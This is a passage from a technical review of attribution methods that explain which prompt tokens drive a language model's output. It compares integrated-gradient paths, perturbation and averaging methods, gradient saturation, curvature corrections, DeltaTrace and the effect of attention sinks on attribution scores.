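Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured how far the points on the path are from the nearest real word and designed a path that stays closer. Their method starts at the real word and picks an "anchor" from that word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space. It adjusts the anchor's vector so that every dimension moves steadily towards the baseline, then repeats the search from the anchor. For BERT on a set of movie reviews, the better of two variants reduced the average distance to a real word from 0.302 to 0.173. Sanyal and Ren report that their method gave better attributions than older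 gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

Enguehard raised a different objection. Integrated Gradients moves all words at the same time, so the blended sentence could mean something quite different from the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and keeps all the others at their real values. Completeness then holds for each word separately:

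$$\sum_j A_{ij} = F(x) - F(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attribution to dimension $j$ of word $i$. The right-hand side is the leave-one-out score with a mask as the baseline. Apart from numerical error and a final rescaling, the method therefore uses dozens of gradient computations per word to get a number that one extra run of the model provides. The sum also doesn't depend on the intermediate points. Enguehard credits the method's good results to interpolated sentences that keep their meaning, but based on the equation, the results seem to come from masking single words in otherwise intact sentences.

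Those results also weaken the case for Sanyal and Ren's path. One of Enguehard's measures is the change in the log-probability of the predicted class when the top 20% of words are masked, so a lower score is better. On one set of movie reviews, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, Sequential Integrated Gradients scored −2.02, ordinary Integrated Gradients −1.96 and Sanyal and Ren's discretized version −1.69. All three used the mask baseline, whereas Sanyal and Ren had used padding. With the better baseline, the straight path was no longer at a disadvantage.

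Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, from Sinha Roy and Kundu, combines the two kinds of path. It places evenly spaced points on the straight line and moves each to a nearby real word. For BERT on long movie reviews, the median gap between the summed attributions and the score change fell from 110% with Sanyal and Ren's path to 15%. The new method also did better on most measures of attribution quality. But it used a mask baseline while Sanyal and Ren's used padding, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the path.

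All three variants were developed on encoders, mostly for sentiment classification. The evidence on decoders is mixed and concerns ordinary Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) tested six decoder-only models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They measured how much the prediction changed when they removed information in proportion to each token's score. They expressed the result as a logarithm relative to random scores, so 0 means no better than chance. Integrated Gradients averaged 2.4 to 3.4 on three GPT models but only 0.1 to 0.3 on three OPT models.

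Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, found no advantage for Integrated Gradients over a random ranking. They had a second model rewrite the highest-ranked words of a movie review until Gemma-2b, fine-tuned to classify reviews, changed its prediction. The better the ranking, the fewer changes this should take. With Integrated Gradients, 44% to 46% of the tokens had to be changed, the same as with a random ranking, compared with 32% to 35% when words were ranked by the length of the gradient. Integrated Gradients may have done poorly partly because they used only five steps along the path.

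In the more recent tests by Liu and colleagues, Fisher or Temperature Scope outperformed older gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, in 10 of 12 comparisons. Integrated Gradients won one of the other two. Normalisation may partly explain its weak results. Modern models rescale the vector at each position to a standard size before each layer, so halving an embedding changes little. Much of the output change may then happen in a short stretch near the zero baseline, where the input least resembles text.

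Mixture-of-experts models add jumps to the path. In Nguyen's experiment with OLMoE-1B-7B, these jumps made the completeness gap large and erratic. Nguyen froze the routing by storing the experts chosen for the real input and reusing them along the whole path, letting only their relative weights vary. This reduced the gap for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200 steps.

A programming error probably doesn't explain the gap, because the same code gave almost exact results on a linear model. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models showed similar instability, but on a diffusion model the gap generally shrank with more steps and reached 13% at 2,048. With freezing, however, the attribution leaves out whatever a token contributed by changing the choice of experts.

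Even with routing recomputed, Nguyen's rankings beat random orders for 91% of the target tokens in a deletion test, and their quality was only weakly related to the size of the completeness gap. On such a model, an analyst may be able to trust that P1 ranks above P2, but not that P1 accounts for 60% of the score.

### Deleting, overwriting and rewriting

Perturbation methods need no path, but they still require a choice about what replaces the missing text. The simplest choice is to delete the text and put nothing in its place. Deleting P1 makes the prompt nine tokens shorter, so every later token moves nine positions earlier. Many current models encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions. In these models, deleting P1 leaves the distances within the remaining text unchanged, but deleting P2 moves the answer 15 tokens closer to P1. The score for P2 then reflects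 this change in distance as well as the loss of P2's content. Deletion can also remove the first token, which often has an influence that its meaning does not explain.

Overwriting P2 with 15 filler tokens preserves all the positions, but it can produce stranger text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how strange. They called a perturbed review unnatural if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original reviews, so about 1% of ordinary reviews would count as unnatural. They repeated the measurement with three attribution methods choosing the words to change. For Gemma-2b-instruct, a general-purpose chat model, the results were:

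| Change to the top-ranked words | Unnatural reviews |
|---|---|
| Delete them | 20% to 81% |
| Block attention to them | 63% to 81% |
| Overwrite them with a mask token | 93% to 99% |
| Overwrite them with an "unknown word" token | 97% to 100% |
| Have another language model rewrite them | 1% to 11% |

For the version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on reviews, no kind of change made more than 2.3% of the texts unnatural.

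A mask token is one of the worst fillers for the chat model, although it is one of the best for encoders. Bastings and colleagues also found the opposite of this table's result for deletion. When they ran LIME on BERT and LSTM classifiers, deleting words gave less precise attributions on average than replacing them. Advice from the encoder literature needs a new test before it is applied to chat models.

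Rewriting keeps the text natural, but the new words can also affect the answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained their rewriting models to push the verdict towards the other label, which suits testing attributions. In the bridge example, a rewriting model could replace the 1931 in P1 with 1934, and the wrong answer would become less likely partly because the prompt now contained the correct year twice.

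ReAGent, the method that Zhao and Shan propose, replaces many words at random and learns from the results. It works as follows:

1. Give every input token a random score.
2. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with words that the encoder RoBERTa predicts.
3. Measure the drop $\Delta p$ in the probability of the target token.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens by $\log \frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ and lower those of all other tokens by the same amount.
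5. Repeat until replacing the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores leaves the target among the model's top three predictions.

If replacing "1931" and several other words lowers the probability of the error from 0.6 to 0.1, $\Delta p$ is 0.5 and each replaced word's score rises by 1.1. Most of these words did not cause the drop, but unlike "1931", they will not be replaced every time the probability falls. Zhao and Shan average three runs to reduce the effect of chance.

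On sentences that hint at a specific word, such as "Tennessee" before "Nashville", ReAGent scored 5.4 on the logarithmic scale described above, and the next best method, Integrated Gradients, scored 1.9. The prompts were short, averaging 35 to 50 tokens across the three datasets.

The plausible words may not have caused this success. In an appendix, Zhao and Shan compared RoBERTa's predictions with words drawn at random from the vocabulary. On the measure just quoted, random words scored higher for all six models. On a second measure, which checks whether the top-ranked tokens are enough to preserve the prediction, random words scored higher for four of the six. RoBERTa's advantage was speed, since it needed an average of 108 to 364 rounds, depending on the model, while random words needed 3,126 to 4,878. However, both measures zero out parts of embeddings, so natural replacements may not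 score higher on them even if they give more accurate attributions.

### Averaging over many alternatives

A single replacement makes the score depend on an accident of choice. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes many random subsets of the context instead. After each removal it computes the probability of the original answer, and then it fits a linear model to the results:

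$$F(m) \approx b + \sum_i w_i m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if source $i$ (usually a sentence) stays in the prompt and 0 if it is removed, and the weight $w_i$ is the source's attribution. The fit includes a penalty that sets most weights to zero. This makes the method practical for long documents, where only a few sentences are likely to matter and there are too many subsets to test them all. Nguyen classes ContextCite as a method that explains the complete answer by the prompt, since it gives no attribution to the answer's own words.

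Averaging changes how credit is divided between sentences that work together. Suppose a token has a log-probability of −1 when two sentences are both present and −5 when either or both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each sentence 4, for a total of 8, although removing both lowers the log-probability by only 4. An ordinary linear fit to all four combinations gives each sentence 2, which adds up to the correct total. But the fitted values are −2, −4, −4 and −6, so each is off by 1. A linear fit can therefore divide the credit sensibly without showing that both sentences were necessary.

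The number of random perturbations also matters more as the input grows. Bastings and colleagues found this with LIME, which also uses a linear fit. They tested BERT on movie reviews of around 200 tokens, with a rule that depended on the order of two tokens. Raising the number of perturbations from 100 to 1,000 increased precision from 44% to 70%, but raising it to 3,000 added only one more percentage point.

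Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over words rather than subsets. Their score compares the probability of the answer $y$ given the real prompt $x$ with its average probability over every token $v$ that could stand at position $i$:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_v q_i(v)\, p(y \mid x_{i \to v})}$$

The weight $q_i(v)$ is the probability of $v$ at that position given the rest of the prompt. A decoder predicts only forwards, but Bayes' rule turns its predictions into the required weights:

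$$q_i(v) \propto p(v \mid x_{<i})\; p(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, v)$$

The method therefore needs no artificial baseline, and the prompt keeps its length.

Suppose the rest of the bridge prompt gives 1931 a probability of 0.2 as the year in P1 and divides the other 0.8 among different years. The model writes "1931" in S2 with probability 0.6 when P1 contains 1931, and with probability 0.0025 (a log-probability of about −6) when P1 contains any other year. The average probability is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.122, so the year's score is log(0.6/0.122) = 1.6. Replacing 1931 with 1928 alone gave a score of 5.5. Averaging gives a lower score because the average includes the original year. A token that the model can easily guess from its surroundings will therefore score close to zero, however much the answer relies on it.

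A negative score means that other tokens would have made the answer more likely. Shilpika and colleagues used a negative score to repair a prompt. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had given a muddled reply to a question about the Cassini space probe, and part of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, scored below zero. When they changed only that word to "Sentence", which the calculation favoured, the model answered coherently.

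The method requires a great deal of computation, because each position requires scoring the answer once for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the 24 prompt tokens of the bridge example would need 2.4 million scoring runs. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most likely tokens, but have not yet tried this. They tested the score on seven prompts with eight models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. In most cases it did better than five other methods or came close to them.

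### An answer written for a different prompt

To attribute "1931" to the prompt alone, Integrated Gradients has to leave S1 and "It opened in" unchanged. Nguyen does this with a baseline that differs by position:

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} b & \text{for a prompt token} \\ x_i & \text{for a token of the generated prefix} \end{cases}$$

Here $b$ is the stand-in, such as the zero embedding. Integrated Gradients multiplies each average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero throughout the prefix. The prefix therefore gets no attribution, and the prompt's scores add up to the difference in the model's output between the real prompt and a blank prompt, both followed by the same prefix.

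Sundararajan and colleagues used the same technique in 2017 to keep a sentence's start and end markers out of an explanation. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to diffusion models by masking the prompt and leaving the tokens generated so far in place.

This differs from computing scores for all tokens and discarding the prefix's scores, because the prefix now stays intact along the whole path. When Nguyen compared the two procedures on OLMoE-1B-7B, the rank correlation between their scores for prompt tokens was only 0.63.

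At the start of this path, however, the model receives an empty prompt followed by a statement that the Alder Bridge is the work of Ines Marlow. Perturbation methods create similar mismatches. If the year in P1 is changed to 1928, the model has to score an answer that says 1931, which it might never have written from that prompt. Natural replacement words do not solve this, since the prompt and answer can each be fluent and still not match. The mismatch also grows with the length of the answer. If a change to the prompt lowers the log-probability of each answer token by 0.1 on average, an answer of 500 tokens becomes $e^{50}$ times less likely, a factor of more than $10^{21}$.

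Rescoring the old answer can also hide the effect of the change. With 1928 in P1, S2 still says the bridge opened in 1931, so the model can still calculate "three" in S3, and P1 gets almost no credit for that word. A model that answered the changed prompt from scratch and made the same kind of mistake would write 1928 in S2 and call the bridge six years old in S3, because P1 determines the number.

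Generating new answers avoids the mismatch but makes a token-by-token comparison difficult, because the new answer may have no token that corresponds to "three". Shilpika and colleagues first scored the original answers, then replaced individual prompt tokens with likely alternatives and let the models answer again. The models often repeated the original answer word for word when the replaced token had a score near zero, but did so less often, and gave more varied answers, when its score was high. At least on short prompts and small models, rescoring the original answer gave a fair indication of which prompt words would change the answer if replaced.

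## Why do gradients vanish where the model is confident?

A plain gradient uses only the real input, not the baseline. Where the score is almost flat around that input, the gradient is close to zero, even if replacing P1 would change the answer. Researchers call this saturation. In the simplest case, the model is nearly certain of its next token.

### A choice between two tokens

Suppose "1931" and "1934" are the only possible tokens, and let the margin $z$ be the logit of "1931" minus the logit of "1934". The softmax then gives "1931" the probability $p$:

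$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \log p = -\log(1+e^{-z}), \qquad \frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1-p$$

The slope of the log-probability is therefore the probability of the other token, which shrinks quickly as the margin grows:

| Margin $z$ | $p$ | $\log p$ | Slope, $1-p$ | Second derivative, $-p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2689 | −1.3133 | 0.7311 | −0.1966 |
| 2 | 0.8808 | −0.1269 | 0.1192 | −0.1050 |
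| 4 | 0.9820 | −0.0181 | 0.0180 | −0.0177 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 | 0.0003 | −0.0003 |

Suppose that changing P1 moves the margin from 8 to −1, which makes "1934" the more likely token. The log-probability of "1931" falls by 1.31, an average slope of 0.146 over the nine units. Extrapolating from the gradient at $z = 8$ gives a fall of only 0.003, which is more than 400 times too small. The gradient is correct at $z = 8$, but most of the fall happens at much lower margins.

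Training pushes models towards such points. A language model learns by raising the log-probability of the correct next token, and the slope it follows is the same $1-p$, which shrinks as the model learns a pattern. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an early paper on Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) similarly hypothesize that in image classifiers, the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features.

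Explaining the margin itself avoids the problem, because its slope is 1 everywhere in this example. A contrast between "1931" and "1934" does this, which is another argument for contrastive targets. But it only helps with flatness that comes from the final softmax. When Sundararajan and colleagues brightened photographs step by step from black, the class probability levelled off for most images at about a fifth of full brightness. The scores before the softmax and the outputs of intermediate layers flattened too.

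### Saturation inside attention

Attention also uses a softmax. At each position, an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) computes a score for every earlier position, and the softmax turns these scores into weights. If one score $a$ changes while the others stay the same, its weight $s$ follows the same S-shaped curve as $p$ above, with slope $s(1-s)$. At a weight of 0.9997 the slope is only 0.0003, yet lowering the score by nine units would cut the weight to 0.27. A weight close to 0 responds just as little to small changes in its score.

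A gradient can reach an earlier token through its value vector, which holds the information that the head copies, or through the score, which determines how much the head copies. When the attention weight is close to 1, the gradient passes through the value vector normally, but almost none passes through the score. The gradient might therefore credit the "1931" in P1 with supplying the year, but give little credit to the words that led the head to select that year over the "1934" in P2. The analyst needs that missing credit in the bridge example because the error is in the selection.

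Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, found this problem when using gradients to estimate the effects of a model's internal components. A component's true effect is how much the output changes when the component's value is replaced with its value from another prompt. In Pythia-12B, many components with large true effects ranked low in the gradient-based estimates. Most of these were queries and keys, the vectors from which an attention head computes its scores, and many of them could change the attention weights considerably.

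To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly after the replacement and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This removed many of the misses and took less computation in total than two extra runs of the model. They also found another cause of small gradients. A component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so a slight error in either estimate causes the method to miss the component.

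Gradients can vanish even when no attention weight is close to 0 or 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient of a target score $F$ with respect to one attention score:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

Here $g_j$ is the effect on $F$ of giving position $j$ a little more weight. If the positions that receive most of the weight carry similar information, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are close to zero, because lowering one position's score shifts weight to others with similar information.

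Suppose that when the model predicts "three", a head gives a weight of 0.49 to the "1931" in P1, 0.49 to the "1931" in S2 and 0.02 to everything else. Suppose also that the target score equals the total weight on the two years. The gradient of the target score with respect to each year's attention score is then 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01, even though blocking both years would lower the target score from 0.98 to 0. Leave-one-out also misses this dependence, because blocking one year shifts most of its weight to the other and lowers the target score only to 0.96.

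Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Their method, GIM, recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which evens out the weights and brings in positions with different information. The evidence for this step is mixed. They tested GIM with and without it on six datasets, measuring how far the prediction fell when they removed the highest-scored tokens. The step improved the result on all six datasets for the smallest Llama model, by 0.01 to 0.04, but worsened it on five of the six for Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

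In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) also found that GIM estimated the effects of single components less accurately than the plain gradient did on 12 of 13 tasks. Part of the reason may be that GIM is designed to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together.

### Why long answers make this worse

The model is often uncertain about the first token of an error. In the earlier example, it gave "1931" a probability of 0.6, so the slope of the log-probability was 0.4. Once S2 has stated that the bridge opened in 1931, the subtraction in S3 has only one correct result, and the model may give "three" a probability of 0.9997. The slope is then only 0.0003, even though "three" depends strongly on S2 and might have been unlikely if S2 had said 1934.

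A summed target makes the imbalance worse. The word "therefore" in S3 is optional, so its probability might be 0.3 and its slope 0.7. If the logits of both words respond equally strongly to the input, "therefore" contributes about 2,000 times as much as "three" to the sentence's gradient. The attribution would mostly reflect a choice of style.

Longer answers also repeat more. S1 repeats the name from P1 and S2 repeats its year, so later words can draw on several copies of the same fact. Edin and colleagues describe this situation.

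These arguments come from the formulas, not from measurements. The saturation experiments in this section used images, short texts or single predictions, so they show that the mechanisms are real but not how much of a typical long answer is saturated. An analyst can at least check the target token's probability before relying on its gradient, and switch to a contrast if that probability is close to 1.

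### Integrated Gradients and the flat part of the path

Integrated Gradients was designed for this problem. If the path in the two-token example runs from a margin of −1 to a margin of 8, the integral of $1-p$ is 1.31, even though the slope at the end is almost zero. The method also handles duplicate evidence. Suppose two sentences each add 4.5 to the margin. Removing either one leaves a margin of 3.5 and lowers the log-probability by only 0.03, which is the score leave-one-out gives each sentence. Integrated Gradients gives each 0.66, half of their joint effect.

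Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small language model, an LSTM trained on newspaper text. They took the first ten words of 20 passages and gradually scaled the word embeddings from zero to their real values. In all but one case, the probability of the next word started near zero, fluctuated, and then flattened out as the embeddings neared their real values.

In another example, given "the shareholders claimed more", the model assigned "than" a probability of 0.53. Integrated Gradients attributed 0.66 to "more", 0.19 to "claimed" and negative amounts to the other two words. The plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009, smaller in magnitude than those for "claimed" and "shareholders". The final softmax is most responsive near a probability of 0.5, so the small gradient must have come from earlier in the network. Explaining a logit or a contrast instead of the probability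 would not have fixed it.

The flat part of the path can still distort the attributions. It is harmless in the two-token example because the second half of the path, from a margin of 3.5 to 8, contributes only 2% of the total. With many inputs, however, a flat score means only that the contributions cancel. One token's attribution can rise by 3 and another's fall by 3 while the score stays constant, and completeness still holds.

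*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured saturation in three image classifiers. The study split each integration path at the point where the class logit had made 90% of its total rise. For Inception-v3, that point was on average 28% of the way along the path. The rest of the path accounted for a tenth of the rise, but its attributions were about 2.5 times as large as those from the first part. For the other two networks, the ratio was 1.7 to 1.8. Most of the attribution in all three networks therefore came from saturated gradients, which integrated gradients is meant to avoid.

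Their remedy, Split Integrated Gradients, keeps only the part of the path before the 90% point. Its rankings did better than those from the full path in deletion tests on all three networks, and they changed less when noise was added to the image. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates on the part of the path where the output changes, while *IG2* (2024) replaces both the straight path and the baseline.

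It is unclear whether this advice carries over to language models. Darkening a photograph still leaves a photograph, but if most of the change in the score for a text happens near the zero baseline, cutting off the flat part of the path would discard the points that most resemble the real prompt. Miglani and colleagues also recommend plotting the score and the size of the gradient along the path, which would show whether this is happening before anyone interprets the attributions.

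### Do second derivatives help?

If the slope is zero, the next thing to try is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* combines it with two other measurements:

$$A_i = M_i \, (\beta S_i + \gamma K_i)$$

$M_i$ is token $i$'s share of the information that attention carries to the target position. $S_i$ measures the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. $K_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after masking the token. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5.

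The argument for $S_i$ is that curvature determines how the score changes when the gradient is zero. But in the two-token example, the second derivative of the log-probability is $-p(1-p)$, which is also −0.0003 at a margin of 8. A second-order estimate of moving the margin to −1 is

$$-9(1-p) - \frac{81}{2}\,p(1-p) \approx -0.003 - 0.014 = -0.017$$

The true change is −1.31, so adding curvature raises the recovered share from 0.2% to 1.3%.

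The two illustrations in the HETA paper have the same weakness. One is $\log(1+e^z)$ at very negative $z$. This is the two-token log-probability with its signs flipped, so its curvature vanishes together with its slope. The other is a unit that outputs exactly zero for all negative inputs, where every derivative is also zero.

HETA can still detect the dependence through its masking term, $K_i$, which is 1.31 if masking a token moves the margin from 8 to −1. In this case, the useful part of HETA is therefore a perturbation method, which needs an extra run of the model for every token. Since $K_i$ is never negative, it also gives positive credit to a token like the "1934" in P2, whose removal would make the error more likely.

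HETA's experiments do not show whether the curvature term or the masking term matters more. On a test with GPT-J of how strongly the output shifts when the high-scored inputs are disturbed (higher is better), curvature alone scored 2.89, masking alone 2.23, and the full method 9.78. In a comparison with annotated evidence, masking alone did better than curvature alone, with an F1 score of 0.82 against 0.68, and the full method scored 0.89.

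HETA's main alignment results are harder to interpret. The metric scales all attribution scores to total 1, then subtracts the total attribution on an unrelated passage from the total on annotated evidence. Under this definition, the result cannot exceed 1, but HETA's reported values range from 4.25 to 5.10. The appendix repeats the scaling rule without explaining the larger values, so they don't show how much attribution falls on the evidence.

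Correcting for curvature can improve gradient estimates when the change is small. Zhang and Wang added a second-order correction to gradient estimates for internal components and measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects. When GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right name, the correction reduced the average error from 18% to 12%. On the same task with Pythia-410M, where the changes were unusually large, it increased the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at each one reduced the error to 18%, about the same as Integrated Gradients with ten steps.

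The two-token example behaves similarly. Five second-order steps give an estimated change of 1.18, or 90% of the true value. Most of the improvement comes from using intermediate points, as Integrated Gradients does.

Zhang and Wang also use curvature to judge the gradient, dividing the second-order term by the first-order estimate and distrusting the gradient when the ratio exceeds about 0.3. In the two-token example, both terms shrink together, so the ratio is 0.014 to 0.003, or 4.5. It therefore flags a saturated gradient that the second-order correction can't repair. With Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

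### Replacing tangents with secants

The remedy of Kramár and colleagues measures a finite change at one operation, the attention softmax, and uses gradients everywhere else. DeltaTrace, the method from Liang and colleagues, uses finite changes throughout the network. It scores the same stored answer twice, once with the real prompt and once with end-of-sequence tokens in place of the prompt tokens under study. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies tangent slopes, the derivatives at the real input. DeltaTrace instead uses secant slopes, which connect the values from the two runs. For an operation that turns $a$ into $h$, the slope is

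$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta a} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

where 1 marks the real run and 0 the masked run. A single backward pass combines these slopes into one effective slope $m_i$ for each token's embedding. The token's attribution is the dot product of $m_i$ with the difference between its real embedding and the end-of-sequence embedding.

The final softmax needs a special rule, because all the logits can change together. For each candidate token $k$, DeltaTrace computes a kind of average of its two probabilities:

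$$\ell_k = \frac{p_{1,k} - p_{0,k}}{\log p_{1,k} - \log p_{0,k}}$$

The slope of the target's log-probability with respect to its own logit is then $1 - \ell_y / \sum_k \ell_k$, where $y$ is the target token. With margins of 8 and −1, $\ell$ is 0.557 for "1931" and 0.095 for "1934", which gives a slope of 0.146. This is the average slope given at the start of this section, and multiplying it by nine units gives the full change of 1.31.

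In attention, both the weights $P$ and the values $V$ can differ between the runs. The output $Y = PV$ changes by

$$\Delta Y = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

where the bars stand for averages over the two runs. Take a head that reads one number from one token. In the masked run the weight is 0.3 and the value 2, and in the real run they are 1 and 10. The output rises from 0.6 to 10, a change of 9.4. The rule assigns 0.65 × 8 = 5.2 to the change in value and 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 to the change in weight, which add up to 9.4. An ordinary gradient would pass almost nothing back through the weight, because a softmax weight of nearly 1 is saturated. DeltaTrace passes the 4.2 back to whatever raised the weight, so words that steer the selection can get credit.

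Each rule exactly reproduces the change in its operation's output. Liang and colleagues prove that the token attributions therefore add up to the difference in the target score between the two runs. The method achieves this completeness without integrating along a path, so it avoids the error from using a finite number of steps. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and it had the best deletion scores on most of their tasks.

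The proof guarantees the total but not how DeltaTrace divides it. Splitting joint changes equally between weights and values is a reasonable convention, but other splits would also preserve the total. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in a 2016 paper that DeepLIFT, an older method that also passes differences backward, can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. The objection probably applies to DeltaTrace too, because it also has a separate rule for each operation.

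Secants also can't help when the score barely changes. If an analyst masks only P1, S2 still supplies the wrong year, so the margin for "three" might fall only from 8 to 7. The log-probability changes by 0.0006, so any method with completeness has just 0.0006 to distribute among the tokens of P1. Attributing the margin instead would give those tokens a total of 1, but that is still small compared with what they contributed when the model first wrote "1931".

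## Why do uninformative tokens receive so much credit?

Saturated gradients can give an important word too little credit, but attribution methods also give high scores to uninformative tokens, such as a start-of-text marker, a comma or the word "the". One likely cause is the attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention while carrying little information. The sink is usually the first token of the input, which in many models is the start-of-text marker. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers* and stress that a token is a sink only if the attention it receives is both high and out of proportion to what it contributes.

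### How common sinks are

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count an attention head as having a sink on the first token if the attention weight that token receives, averaged over all positions in a text (usually of 64 tokens), exceeds 0.3. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B had a sink, compared with 97% in Mistral-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. With random tokens instead of text, the figure for Llama-3-8B was still 91%, so the sink hardly depends on what the text means.

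In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues applied a stricter threshold of 0.8 to the Llama 3.1 models. 46% of the heads exceeded it in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, tested whether the first token draws attention because of its word or its position. In layers 4 to 11, the first position received an average of 56% of the attention from later tokens. Blanking out the token there made no difference, but replacing its position vector with the second token's cut its share to under 2%. They also point out that other architectures lack parts of GPT-2's mechanism and still form attention sinks, so a fix for one model may not work for another.

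### Why they form

The most common explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere. If nearly all of it goes to a token with a tiny value vector, the head's output is close to zero. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, whose value vector is the shortest in the example.

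Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models cannot solve some tasks without attention sinks. In one such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. If a single-layer model put substantial weight on ordinary tokens where the output should be zero, their value vectors would have to be almost zero, and the model could not output their average at the trigger. At those zero-output positions, it therefore has to put nearly all its weight on the first token. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears at some position in at least one layer. ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, can solve the task without a sink.

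Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also keep the vectors of different tokens from becoming too similar as they pass through many layers. They found that changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B affected the other tokens' vectors much more if the start token was missing. Small models that they trained on texts of only 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts formed many. This account is compatible with the first, because a head that adds nothing to a token's vector also doesn't mix in information from other tokens.

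The first token is a natural place for a sink because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token can attend only to itself, so attention never gives it information from the rest of the text. If the first token is always the same marker, its vectors are the same for every prompt, so its score can't explain why the model wrote "1931" for this one.

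Some recent architectures largely remove sinks. Gated attention multiplies each head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1, so the output can fall to near zero without a sink. Su and colleagues report that this cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and that Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use it. Another variant, Softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which allows the weights to total less than one. It reduced the first token's share from 65% to 3.3%. Both changes require training a model from scratch, so they don't help an analyst explain an answer from a model trained without them.

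### One head, scored four ways

Suppose a head helps the model write "1931" in S2. It gives a weight of 0.9 to the start token, whose value vector has length 0.02, and a weight of 0.1 to the "1931" in P1, whose value vector has length 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the two vectors. If they are perpendicular, the tokens score as follows:

| Score | Start token | "1931" in P1 |
|---|---|---|
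| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Contribution (weight × length of value vector) | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| Relative length of the gradient at the value vector | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Change in the output when the token is masked | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Attention favours the start token by nine to one, yet the year contributes more than five times as much to the output.

Masking also gives the start token a lot of credit, but for a different reason. When the start token is masked, the remaining attention weights must still add up to one, so the year's weight rises from 0.1 to 1 and its contribution grows tenfold. The large change comes from this increase, not from losing the start token's own contribution of 0.018.

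The sign of the resulting score is hard to predict. If a larger contribution from the year makes "1931" more likely, masking the start token raises the target score, so leave-one-out gives that token a negative score. But in a complete model, masking it disturbs many heads at once. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model on texts that all began with the same marker. Removing the marker raised the model's average loss per token from 2.69 to 7.56, making each correct token about 130 times less likely on average. Leave-one-out would then give the marker a large positive score for almost any word in the answer, right or wrong. That score would be accurate, since the model does depend on the marker, but it would not help find the cause of an error. Contrasting "1931" with "1934" should cancel much of that score.

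### How sinks enter gradient scores

Gradients flow backward along the same attention weights that carry information forward. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, write the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ as

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $a_{ts}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output at position $t$. A sink has a large weight in every term, so it collects gradients from all over the text. In models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the gradient at the first token's input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times as long as the average for the next 31 tokens.

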